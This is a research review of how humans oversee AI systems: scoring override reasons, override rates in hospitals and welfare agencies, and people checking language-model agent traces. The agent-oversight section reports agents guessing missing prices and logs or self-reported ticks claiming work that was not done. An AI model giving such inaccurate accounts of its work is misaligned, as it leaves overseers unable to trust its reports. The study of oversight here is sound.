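Whether a reason has to name the fault depends on what the researchers want to know. A user who shows that Detour is $3 cheaper has justified her rejection, even if she doesn't know why the robot got it wrong. A diagnosis is more useful to the people who repair the system. In *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, the experts concluded from one flaw that the game-playing agent needed more training in situations where its bases were close to destruction. Dodge (2022),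 in *Explanations and Processes to Enable Humans to Assess*, proposes testing assessment methods by altering an agent in a controlled way and checking whether the method exposes the alteration.

A reason can pass all three tests even if the person didn't act on it. To check, researchers can remove the problem the person complained about and see whether they change their mind. If the user says she rejected Middle because Detour takes only 15 minutes, researchers could tell her that a broken lift has raised Detour's time to 22 minutes today. Middle would then be the best route, so she should accept it. Or they could correct the robot's map so that it proposes Detour, which she should accept. If she refuses, she probably had some other objection.

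People with two good reasons can fail this test unfairly. Suppose the robot proposes Direct, and the user rejects it because it crosses three private areas. Avoiding them is worth $6 to her and Detour takes only five minutes longer, so her reason is sufficient. If those areas were empty, Direct would cost her $18. She should still reject it, because Detour costs $17 and has fewer collisions. Researchers therefore need to ask for all of a person's objections before removing one.

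*ReplayRCA* (2026) automates a version of the repair test for software agents. A language model reads the record of a failed run, names one step and proposes a different action for it. The test restores the situation just before that step, takes the new action and lets the agent continue on its own. It repeats this several times and scores the diagnosis by how often the agent completes the task. The test removes or shortens any free text in the proposed action so that the model can't pass by including instructions for the agent.

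Rerunning the agent with the correction gives researchers a measurement instead of an opinion about the diagnosis. They also need to rerun it without the correction for comparison, because the agent generates every later step afresh and might succeed the second time anyway. A successful correction may also compensate for an earlier mistake instead of identifying it. For example, if a robot has entered the wrong corridor, telling it to turn round will save the delivery, but the fault was in the step that sent it there.

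### Agreement between raters

People usually give their reasons in their own words, so researchers write a set of codes to classify them, such as "names the fault" or "compares the plan with an alternative". At least two raters apply the codes independently. The raters should not know which group a participant was in. They should also not know how the decision turned out, since people judge the same decision more harshly after a bad outcome.

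Keeping raters blind is difficult when some participants have seen an explanation. A participant who has read that Detour would take five minutes longer and avoid three private areas can copy those figures into her answer. The wording may reveal her group, and she may get full credit for repeating the explanation. Asking her about a route the explanation didn't cover would better test whether she understood the comparison.

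Raters can also agree often by chance. Suppose two raters read 100 reasons, and each judges ten of them sound. They agree on 90 of the 100, which sounds impressive. But if each had picked ten reasons at random, they would have agreed on about 82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here, κ is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. These raters agree on only five sound reasons, and each accepted five more that the other rejected. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), two language models sorted the same set of answers and agreed on 95.8% of them, which gave a κ of 0.77.

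High agreement among raters doesn't show that they are right, because they may all be swayed by good writing. *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026) asked people to judge notes about offensive wording, some written by a human and some by an AI. When people judged the notes sentence by sentence, they agreed with the human and the AI about equally often. But when asked which set they preferred overall, 43.9% chose the AI's and 23.4% the human's, apparently because of the style and structure of the AI's notes. Raters who score a whole justification out of ten could likewise credit a fluent participant with insight she doesn't have. Asking them separate yes-or-no questions about each claim should reduce this risk.

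### Finding faults in a game-playing agent

The after-action review is a US Army debriefing method in which participants go over what was supposed to happen, what happened and why. Researchers at Oregon State University adapted it for people who assess AI agents. In early studies, Dodge, Khanna and colleagues found that participants could use an agent's explanations to show that its predictions were false. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment, reported in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (2022).

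Researchers distinguish a failure, which is a visible bad decision, from a fault, which is the mistaken reasoning behind it. An agent with faulty reasoning may still choose well by luck, so anyone deciding when to rely on it has to look at its reasoning as well as its decisions.

The 65 participants had all played strategy games, and none had taken a course in AI. They watched an agent lose a simplified game of StarCraft II. At two points they could inspect part of its search tree, a diagram of the actions it had considered, the outcome it predicted for each, and its estimated chances of winning. The diagrams contained ten known faults. In one, the agent predicted that its opponent would have two units of a type that the opponent could produce only one at a time. The faults had occurred naturally, but Khanna and colleagues exaggerated some that were too subtle for people to find.

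Everyone had to mark problems on the diagram and describe them. The 33 people in the review group also had to say why the agent acted as it did and what they would change, and to finish each row of the diagram before starting another. Participants could earn one point for marking the right place and up to one more for describing the fault, with half a point for a partial description. Two researchers independently scored a fifth of the answers. Their agreement was 80.6% on the Jaccard index, which divides the number of codes both raters gave by the number either gave. This is stricter than a simple percentage because raters get no credit for agreeing that a code doesn't apply, so the two raters in the example above would score only 33%.

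| | With the review | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten faults found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that matched a fault | 18% | 12% |

The review group found almost three times as many faults as the other group. Khanna and colleagues describe these participants as "almost six times as likely" to find any particular fault, but that figure is an odds ratio. The review group also had a higher share of matching reports, so it didn't find more faults just by reporting everything as a fault.

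Still, both groups missed most of the ten faults on the researchers' list, and more than four-fifths of their reports matched none of them. Some of those reports may have been fair criticisms, because the researchers had told participants to report anything they considered a problem but gave credit only for the listed faults.

The review group also spent more time on the task, so the experiment can't show whether people found more faults because they had to give reasons, searched row by row, or looked for longer.

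Giving separate points for place and description is useful because people often identify only part of a problem. One participant noticed that three extra soldiers had appeared between two predictions although nothing in the situation had changed. When asked for the cause, the participant wrote, "I'm not actually sure why, other than a misprediction." An engineer could learn from this that the prediction was wrong, but not what to repair.

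Participants didn't have to accept or reject any of the agent's moves. The results therefore show how well people can find faulty reasoning, but not whether they can tell when it has led to a worse decision.

### Physicians and planted errors

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which researchers scored the reasons given by 72 physicians trained in using AI. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each. The researchers had planted a clinically significant error in three of the recommendations.

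One group of physicians saw only the recommendations. The other also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on standard medical tests, and a traffic light for each recommendation, coloured according to three language models' average confidence that it was right. Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the answers against an expert rubric. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

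According to the trial's registry entry, which the website Syfrah (2026) reproduces, physicians named three possible diagnoses and received one point for each plausible one. They also received one point for each correct finding that supported or opposed a diagnosis, and up to three points for their proposed next steps. Their choice of the most likely diagnosis earned 18 points if it was the most accurate answer and nine if it was reasonable.

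Asking for opposing evidence is a strength because it makes physicians compare diagnoses instead of just defending one. But the "reasoning" score largely measures whether the final diagnosis is right. If a physician can earn points for one supporting and one opposing finding per diagnosis, 18 of the maximum 30 points (60%) depend on the final diagnosis. If the traffic lights led physicians to replace a wrong final diagnosis with the best one in about one case in eight, the average score would rise by 7.6 percentage points even if their reasons didn't improve.

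The rubric also doesn't measure whether physicians identified what was wrong with ChatGPT's recommendation. A physician could see a red light, ignore the advice and reach the right diagnosis independently without finding the planted error. That would be good for the patient and may be all a hospital needs. To learn whether physicians can recognise bad advice, researchers would have to ask them about the advice and report those answers separately from the diagnosis.

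### Reasons made up afterwards

All of these methods assume that the reasons people give are related to why they made their decisions. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) gave a reason to doubt this in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had not chosen, then asked why they had chosen it.

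Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including people who said afterwards that they had noticed something raised the figure to no more than 26%. Participants who missed a swap explained a choice they hadn't made, and some cited features that only the face in their hand had. Three blinded raters found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion between these explanations and explanations of real choices. Johansson and colleagues call the effect choice blindness. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* describes it as widely replicated, including for consumer and moral choices.

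Wu found the same effect when people judged AI systems' answers. Fifty participants each saw 20 pairs of answers and picked the one they thought was better. For four of the pairs, Wu then presented the rejected answer as the participant's choice and asked them to justify it. Participants failed to report 91% of the swaps. One had chosen an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which wrongly said that Lucifer was a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

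An overseer might do something similar. Suppose the user rejects Direct because its line on the map looks ugly. When a form then asks for her reason, she sees on the screen that Detour has fewer collisions and writes that down. Her answer would pass every test except perhaps the repair test, but researchers would learn little from it about how she made the decision.

But people may notice more than they report. Some of Johansson and colleagues' participants gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as a woman's smile, when the woman in the photograph they were holding wasn't smiling. Nine of Wu's participants reported no swaps during the task but described the trick when asked about it later. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* presents evidence from people's pupils and behaviour that they detect some swaps without saying so. They may stay silent because they assume they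 clicked the wrong button or don't want to argue with the experimenter.

People also had little reason to care about many of the choices. Wu cites a study of moral attitudes in which participants noticed between a third and a half of the swaps, far more than with faces. A user who rejects a route because it passes her office may remember her reason well.

A reason can support a rejection even if it didn't cause it. If Detour costs the user $7 less than Direct, she is right to reject Direct, even if she noticed the difference only while filling in the form. Someone deciding whether to uphold her override needs to know whether the reason is true and sufficient, and can check both without knowing what she was thinking.

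A planner's decisions can also be judged by a known standard. Which of two faces is more attractive has no correct answer, so almost any reason will do. But suppose the user had accepted Direct and said she did so because it is the fastest route. It is the fastest, but its speed saves her only $5 compared with Detour, while the extra collisions and private areas cost her $12. An invented defence of a bad plan will usually fail one of the tests if the raters know the facts and her priorities.

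The reply doesn't help researchers predict what she will do next time. If she rejected Direct because of an ugly line, she may accept an equally bad route with a prettier line, however good her written reason was. To predict her choices, researchers need to alter the routes and see how her verdicts change. They could also ask her to compare the options before she gives a verdict, though this might make her more careful than usual.

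### How few planner studies ask for reasons

Researchers who run experiments on planners very rarely collect people's reasons. Layton and colleagues' 1994 study is an exception, since the airline pilots in it thought aloud as they worked. Sukkerd and colleagues did not collect reasons, and Chakraborti and colleagues scored only verdicts in their search-and-rescue game. In a related experiment, people explained plans to a teammate. But according to *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), an overview of that research, they had to say why a given plan was the best one, so their answers don't show how people justify rejecting a bad plan.

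Researchers who study agents that learn by trial and error ask for reasons more often. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) had participants rank an agent's priorities and describe how they worked out the ranking. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) had 70 people identify what in an agent's surroundings had caused it to fail while gathering ingredients for a recipe. Neither task required participants to accept or reject a decision.

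Researchers can learn more from people's written answers than from their verdicts alone. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) sorted people's descriptions of a game-playing agent using 18 codes. Only eight participants pointed out a particular bug, and all of them were in the two groups, out of four, that had seen how the agent scored its options. If the groups were the same size and the display made no difference, this would happen by chance about once in 256 times.

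Such studies are rare, probably in part because reasons take more work to score than verdicts. A computer can score Sukkerd and colleagues' 297 verdicts instantly, while Khanna and colleagues had to compare about 636 written reports with a list of ten faults. No one seems to have published an experiment in which researchers plant different kinds of fault in a planner, ask people to accept or reject its plans, and score their reasons separately from their verdicts. Researchers therefore know much more about how often people reject bad plans than about how often they do so for a good reason.

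## What happens when people at work must justify an override?

Employers often ask staff to give reasons for rejecting a system's decision, but usually not for accepting one. A hospital may ask a physician to choose a reason before dismissing a drug warning, and a welfare agency may ask for a written justification or a supervisor's approval. These requirements create a record that someone can check later, but they also make rejecting a decision more work than accepting it.

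### What a form does to the threshold

Consider again the reviewer who sees 100 plans, 15 of them bad, with a d′ of 1.68. Each bad plan she accepts costs her employer $100, and each good plan she rejects costs $10. Suppose she feels only a twentieth of these losses herself, through her bonus or her reputation, so the two mistakes cost her $5 and 50 cents. If a form costs her effort worth k dollars per rejection, and p is the probability that a plan is bad, she does best to reject it only when

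p × $5 > (1 − p) × $0.50 + k

| Effort per rejection (k) | She rejects if p is above | Bad plans caught | Good plans rejected | Employer's cost of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9% | 88% | 31% | $440 |
| $1 | 27% | 65% | 10% | $604 |
| $3 | 64% | 30% | 1% | $1,060 |

Without a form, her threshold is where her employer would want it, because the ratio between the two costs is the same for both of them. With a $1 form, she rejects far fewer bad plans, although she can recognise them just as well. With a $5 form, she would have no reason to reject even a plan she knew was bad. The form also prevents wrong rejections, so it could help an employer whose staff reject too many good plans, but in this example it costs more than it saves.

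### Having to correct the error

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar burden in a randomised experiment with 2,784 online participants in the US. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and had to say whether the figure was right. The researchers had prepared the figures and planted the errors. Half of the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as wrong, while the other half also had to type in the right one.

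Having to type a correction made participants reject fewer figures, both wrong and right. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but the difference disappeared in an analysis that adjusted for participants' characteristics. Four of the seven scored figures were wrong, so for unadjusted accuracy to be higher, the share of right figures rejected must have fallen by more percentage points than the share of wrong figures accepted rose.

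Having to type a replacement figure may have protected correct figures in another way, because a participant who wrongly suspected one had to look for a better figure in the table and might have noticed that there wasn't one. A form that accepts "looks wrong" as an answer would take effort to fill in without prompting that search. Beck and colleagues suggest that employers who want to avoid the shift could have one group flag errors and another correct them.

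A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. The more sceptical participants caught more errors and were more accurate, and attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. But the sceptics also rejected more of the correct figures, so part of their advantage may have come from a general readiness to reject. Four of the seven figures were wrong, so someone who rejected everything would have scored 57%, and someone who accepted everything 43%. In a job where 15% of the figures were wrong, rejecting too readily would lower accuracy.

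The researchers also offered half of the participants a bonus of £0.75 if they finished in the most accurate 10%. This made no meaningful difference, which isn't surprising, since the bonus was worth an average of 7.5 pence per person. Trying harder may also not have helped with some errors. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two confused digits, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules.

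### Answering for accuracy

Making people accountable can also have the opposite effect. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants who were told they would have to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias than others. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but the difference disappeared when students were held accountable.

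Holding people accountable for their accuracy gives them different incentives from requiring them to justify overrides. Someone accountable for her accuracy may have to defend a wrong acceptance as well as a wrong rejection, so neither choice is safe. She knows this before she decides, which gives her a reason to look at the evidence. Someone who has to justify only her overrides can avoid doing so by accepting everything. She also fills in the justification form after she has decided, which may be too late to make her check more carefully.

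An employer could combine the two by asking for reasons on a random tenth of all decisions, both acceptances and rejections. The reviewer in the example would then fill in about 10 forms for every 100 plans, compared with about 39 if she had to justify every rejection and kept her original threshold. Accepting and rejecting would also involve the same amount of paperwork on average, so the forms wouldn't give her a reason to prefer either. But the employer would learn the reasons for only a tenth of the overrides.

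Making people accountable doesn't always work, however. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in simulated flights and found that telling them they were accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors, but this finding came from a later analysis of the data, and these pilots may have been more careful in other ways too. Professionals may also feel accountable already, so an experimenter's instruction may add little.

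It also matters who will judge the decision. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, note that people sometimes make worse decisions when they try to anticipate someone else's preferences. If a supervisor believes the software is nearly always right, an employee who wants the supervisor's approval has a reason to accept the software's decisions even when she sees a problem.

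### Drug warnings and the reasons for dismissing them

Hospitals hold some of the largest records of overrides and the reasons for them. When a physician prescribes a drug that may be dangerous for a patient, the software displays a warning, and the physician can change the prescription or override the warning. Unlike in the delivery example, the person proposes the decision and the software warns against it, but the override is still the choice that requires a reason.

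In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) studied warnings about drug interactions in 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. Between 2009 and 2011, prescribers overrode 60% of 24,849 warnings. The researchers took eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, and an expert panel judged 338 of these 496 (68%) appropriate.

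The most common reason prescribers gave was "will monitor as recommended". They gave this reason for 121 of the overrides that the panel considered appropriate, but the patients' records showed monitoring in only 43 of these cases (36%). A stated reason can therefore justify an override without accurately describing what the prescriber will do. Prescribers who don't state a reason may still have one. They chose "other" without explanation 80 times, and in 70 of these cases the reviewers found a possible reason in the patient's notes.

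People still often justify overriding a warning by promising to do something later. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) reports on 1,243 warnings about blood pressure treatment for patients with kidney disease. Physicians and other staff overrode 742 of them. In 650 of those cases, they said they would repeat the measurement, review the patient's chart or talk to the patient. Nobody can check such a reason at the time of the override, so it is useful only if someone follows up later.

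The reasons people record for an override can also be meaningless. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined records from two Saudi hospitals, where physicians overrode 95.2% of more than 4.4 million warnings. The recorded reason was "no overridden reason selected" for 38% of these overrides and "physician approved override" for 43%, neither of which explains why the physician overrode the warning. Staff also typed 13,461 comments, of which 68% were nonsense, such as "CCCC".

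Requiring a reason probably did little to discourage overrides in these hospitals, because people could give one with a click. Physicians also had little time to do more, since the software produced 323 warnings for every 100 drugs they ordered for inpatients. But an override with a careless reason could still be appropriate. Two pharmacists reviewed 307 of the overrides and judged 79% appropriate. They sampled similar numbers of most types of warning, so 79% doesn't estimate the rate for all overrides. The share judged appropriate ranged from 43% for warnings about new drug allergies to 100% for suggestions to switch from an injection to an oral drug.

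### A child-welfare tool that showed wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to study how people at work respond to wrong advice. Call workers there decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that calculated a risk score from 1 to 20. If the tool predicted a high enough risk that a child would be placed outside the home, it labelled an investigation mandatory, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without one.

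The tool used some wrong inputs, such as zeros where a family had a record, so it sometimes displayed the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with workers' decisions, using 11,802 reports from before and after the county introduced the tool.

Workers investigated 66% of the cases with a mandatory label, so they overrode the label in about a third of them even though this required approval. When the label was wrong, they overrode it 43% of the time. They were better at noticing when a score was too low than when it was too high. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the others. They clearly discounted scores that were too high only in the highest range.

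These workers paid some attention to the tool. They investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified for a mandatory label before the county introduced it, and 71% afterwards. But they could check the score against what they had heard on the call and against the family's records, which didn't contain the tool's errors. They had also learned to make these decisions without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start the job after such a tool arrives would do as well.

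The comparison treats the recalculated score as correct, although it is only a better prediction. A family wrongly labelled mandatory might still have needed an investigation because of something the caller said. Some errors may also have been too small to affect decisions. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores but paid attention to extreme ones. If Allegheny's workers did the same, an error that moved a score from 9 to 12 would have made little difference.

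### Poland's job centres

Clerks in Poland's job centres hardly ever overrode the software that, from 2014, sorted unemployed people into three profiles. The profile determined what help a person could apply for, and about a third of unemployed people fell into the third profile, which offered almost none. A clerk could change the profile but had to type a justification, and a message on the screen warned that the system recorded every change.

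According to early ministry figures, counsellors changed only 0.58% of profiles, although 49.3% of counsellors had changed at least one. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, attribute this partly to the justification, which took time to write and could be checked by the ministry. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* adds that staff feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. Counsellors were also short of time, with an average of 234 unemployed people each and interviews that averaged 5.2 minutes in December 2014.

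The rate of overrides understates how often counsellors disagreed with the system, because they could influence the profile by choosing which answers to enter. One question was about what made it hard for the person to find work, and none of its 22 possible answers mentioned homelessness. Some counsellors chose the closest answer, such as health restrictions or too much competition. Others made sure homeless people ended up in the third profile, whatever score the software calculated. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, describe such workarounds as invisible to the system. If a counsellor gets the profile she wants by adjusting the answers, the system records that she accepted its decision. Requiring counsellors to justify overrides can therefore hide their disagreement as well as discourage it.

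Allegheny's workers had an override rate of about 34% and Poland's counsellors about 0.6%, although both groups had to do something extra to override their system. Having to justify an override can't explain the whole gap. Allegheny's workers had better information about each case, and the county expected them to consider more than the score. The systems may also have made different numbers of mistakes, and nobody knows how many of the Polish profiles were wrong. The Polish government decided to abolish its system by December 2019, after the constitutional court ruled against how the government had introduced it.

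### The outcome nobody sees

Suppose the delivery robot proposes Direct and its user sends it along Detour instead. If the robot arrives without a collision, she still doesn't know whether it would have hit something on Direct. Researchers can calculate that in an experiment they designed, but an employer usually sees only the outcome of the chosen option.

This makes Allegheny's overrides hard to evaluate. After an investigation, a social worker decides whether the family needs services. Among investigated cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, more than half of those that should have had a higher score led to services, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests that workers were right to investigate many of the cases that the tool had scored too low, but it doesn't show whether they were right to close other cases. If workers closed 43 of 100 cases and investigations of the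 other 57 led to services for 12 families, anywhere from 12 to 55 families could have needed services.

Workers investigated about 45% of cases both before and after the tool arrived, but the share of investigations that led to new services or involved a family with an open case rose from 37% to 44%. They seem to have chosen cases better with the tool, provided that the mix of calls and social workers' standards stayed the same. But this comparison evaluates workers and the tool together, so it can't show whether a particular override was right.

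Hospitals usually rely on experts to judge overrides, which assumes that the experts can recognise the right decision from the records and that their criteria are sound. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of drug warnings. Experts within a study usually agreed closely (κ between 0.79 and 0.97), but the share of overrides they judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100% across studies.

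Some of that range reflects differences in hospitals and types of warning, but the choice of cases and criteria probably matters too. Two of the studies examined drug-interaction warnings for outpatients between 2009 and 2011. The share of overrides judged appropriate was 68% in the study by Slight and colleagues and 12% in the other. Evidence of harm to patients would help settle which criteria are right, but only five of the 23 studies examined it.

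An organisation can learn what would have happened without an override by carrying out a random sample of the decisions that people rejected. If a child-welfare agency investigated 200 randomly chosen cases that its workers had closed, and about 15% of those families needed services, it could estimate that share for all closed cases to within about five percentage points. The estimate assumes that workers don't become less careful because they know a closed case may be investigated anyway. The agency would also have to investigate families whom its workers would have left alone. Deliberately showing workers wrong scores would be worse, and De-Arteaga and colleagues consider such a trial unethical.

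Companies can run such experiments more easily when only profits are at stake. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020), Kesavan and Kushwaha studied merchants at a car-parts retailer who could override a data-driven tool. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. The overrides increased it for products with growing sales but reduced it for mature and declining products, perhaps because past sales are a poorer guide to products that are still gaining buyers.

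Researchers can compare people who override at different rates when an organisation assigns cases more or less at random. Suppose one worker investigates 40 of 100 cases and finds 16 families who need services, while a stricter colleague investigates 60 of another 100 and finds 20. The 20 extra investigations found four more families, so about 20% of the cases on which the two workers would disagree need services.

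That calculation assumes the two groups of cases are alike and that the stricter worker would investigate every case her colleague would. If she is worse at choosing cases, the 20% reflects both her lower skill and her stricter threshold. The method also provides no information about cases that both workers would close.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, notice malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical traits, at least two people must separately confirm a match before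 anyone acts on it.

These duties do not apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*National Law Review*, 2026), an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment software, and to August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

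Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. It also doesn't require them to give reasons, so it leaves employers free to ask for a justification of every override without asking for one when overseers accept the system's decision.

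## Can people catch bad plans and results from language-model agents?

A language-model agent takes a goal in ordinary words, writes a plan and carries it out by browsing websites, running code or editing files. Unlike the delivery robot, whose owner can look up the penalty it assigns to a collision, an agent has no list of penalties for a user to compare with her own priorities. It can describe its priorities if she asks, but the description is more text from the same model and may not match what led to its choices.

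The user's own standard is also less settled. Suppose a parent asks an agent how much annual aquarium passes would save a family that visits four times a year. Day tickets cost $35 for each of the two adults and $25 for the five-year-old, and the toddler gets in free. Four visits cost $380, so the passes, at $300, save $80. If the agent can't find the child's price and guesses $20, it wrongly reports a saving of $60. But if each paid ticket costs $5 more at weekends and the family only goes then, the passes save $140. The parent didn't mention weekends, and she may not think of them until she sees the list of daily prices.

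*The Oversight Fallacy*, a report by Passi and Singh (2026) from the research institute Data & Society, uses the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what a user asks for and what an agent does. The agent may misread the goal, plan badly, or carry out a good plan badly. A person can look for these mistakes in the plan, the actions, or the finished result.

### Small errors in a long record

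Most experiments on agents have looked at finished work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. The agent displays a trace, which is a record of its plan, a description of each action and a series of screenshots.

The study began with 12 employees of a large technology firm, who were asked to run three tasks at once. They could edit the plan, take over the browser and try again.

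| Task | Attempts that ended wrong | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart | 1 of 9 | The order included extra items |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 5 of 10 | The agent usually didn't scroll to the appetizer section |
| Work out the saving from aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | The agent most often guessed the child's price |

Six participants received an aquarium answer based on a guessed price. Three noticed, but none of them then found the right answer. Only two people noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed a log that listed three added items, although the browser had added only two.

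These figures count the tasks that a person and the agent together got wrong. They aren't detection rates, because the researchers planted no errors and the agent made different mistakes for different people. Some of the failures are also debatable. Of the three participants who noticed that aquarium prices varied by day, one wanted to use the average price, one the highest price and one the weekend price. In the recipe task, one of these three also noticed that the agent had found only five of six recipes, but accepted the result as "probably good enough".

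### "The steps seem logical"

Participants found the full trace long and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three summaries by hand from real runs. The Flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The Citation version explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. The Specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside those the agent reported meeting. It also listed the agent's assumptions, such as that the family would bring no guests.

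Twelve employees, eight of them from the earlier study, judged three finished tasks with each summary. Two of the three results were wrong.

| Summary | Correct verdicts on wrong results | Correct verdicts on right results | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The Specification looks best, but each summary had its own set of tasks, so the errors in its tasks may have been easier to find. The difference between 39% and 65% is only six verdicts out of 23. People using the Specification also took longer and went back to the full trace more often, and the extra checking may have helped as much as the layout.

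When participants accepted a wrong answer, the most prominent reason they gave was that the agent's process looked reasonable. Six of the 12 gave this kind of reason. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical", and another that they would have followed a similar process.

This reason is usually true, but it gives little support for accepting the answer. An agent that opens the aquarium's website, looks up the prices, multiplies by four and subtracts has followed a sensible process even if it guessed one of the prices. Suppose that half of all answers are wrong, and that the process looks reasonable for 95% of right answers and 85% of wrong ones. A reasonable-looking process then raises the probability that an answer is right from 50% to just 53%, while an unreasonable one raises the probability that it is wrong from 50% to 75%. Reading through the steps is therefore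 more useful for finding grounds to reject an answer than grounds to accept one. Participants did catch some errors this way. One rejected a result because the agent had never read the reviews it needed to check.

Hiding the process didn't solve the problem, because people then struggled to follow how the agent reached its answer. Some also accepted wrong answers without opening all the screenshots, because the summary included evidence for those answers.

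### Faster checks and more confident mistakes

For their final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the Specification to the full trace. Clicking a requirement took the user to the relevant step and screenshot, and a symbol showed whether the agent had met the requirement, contradicted it or found too little information. Twelve new participants each judged four results with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the results in each set were wrong.

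The researchers report the differences as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of results), with a small correction for sample size. When participants caught an error, they took an average of 271 seconds with the ordinary trace and 230 seconds with the new interface. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so the 41-second reduction gives a g of about −0.67, or −0.65 after the correction. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If the times follow bell curves of equal width, a g of −0.65 means a randomly chosen catch with the new interface would be faster than one with the ordinary trace about 68% of the time.

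Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, a small effect (g = 0.18). The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the study can't rule out either a moderate harm or a large benefit. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong results with each interface, so the whole gain came from two correct results that people rejected with the ordinary trace.

Participants' confidence changed more. When they missed an error, their average confidence on a scale of 1 to 7 was 3.64 with the ordinary trace and 4.82 with the new interface (g = 0.85).

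| Average confidence after accepting | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| A right result | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| A wrong result | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People using the ordinary trace felt less sure of the wrong results they accepted than of the right ones, so rechecking the results they had accepted hesitantly would have caught many of the errors they missed. With the new interface, they felt equally sure of both. This comparison rests on 11 missed errors in each condition, and its confidence interval, from 0.01 to 1.88, barely excludes zero, so it needs repeating with more people.

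The ticks may be partly to blame. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported meeting still got a green tick, and users who relied on the ticks had no independent check of the agent's work. Many participants also opened a browser and redid the task, which may have hidden a difference in accuracy that would appear among people with less time.

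### Reviewing a plan before it runs

Rejecting a bad plan before the agent acts can prevent harm. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 online participants and an agent that ran on GPT-3.5, now a very old model. The agent planned six simulated tasks, including a currency exchange, an alarm and a trip to Japan. Three of the plans were sound and three were flawed. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, approve or change each action during execution, do both, or do neither.

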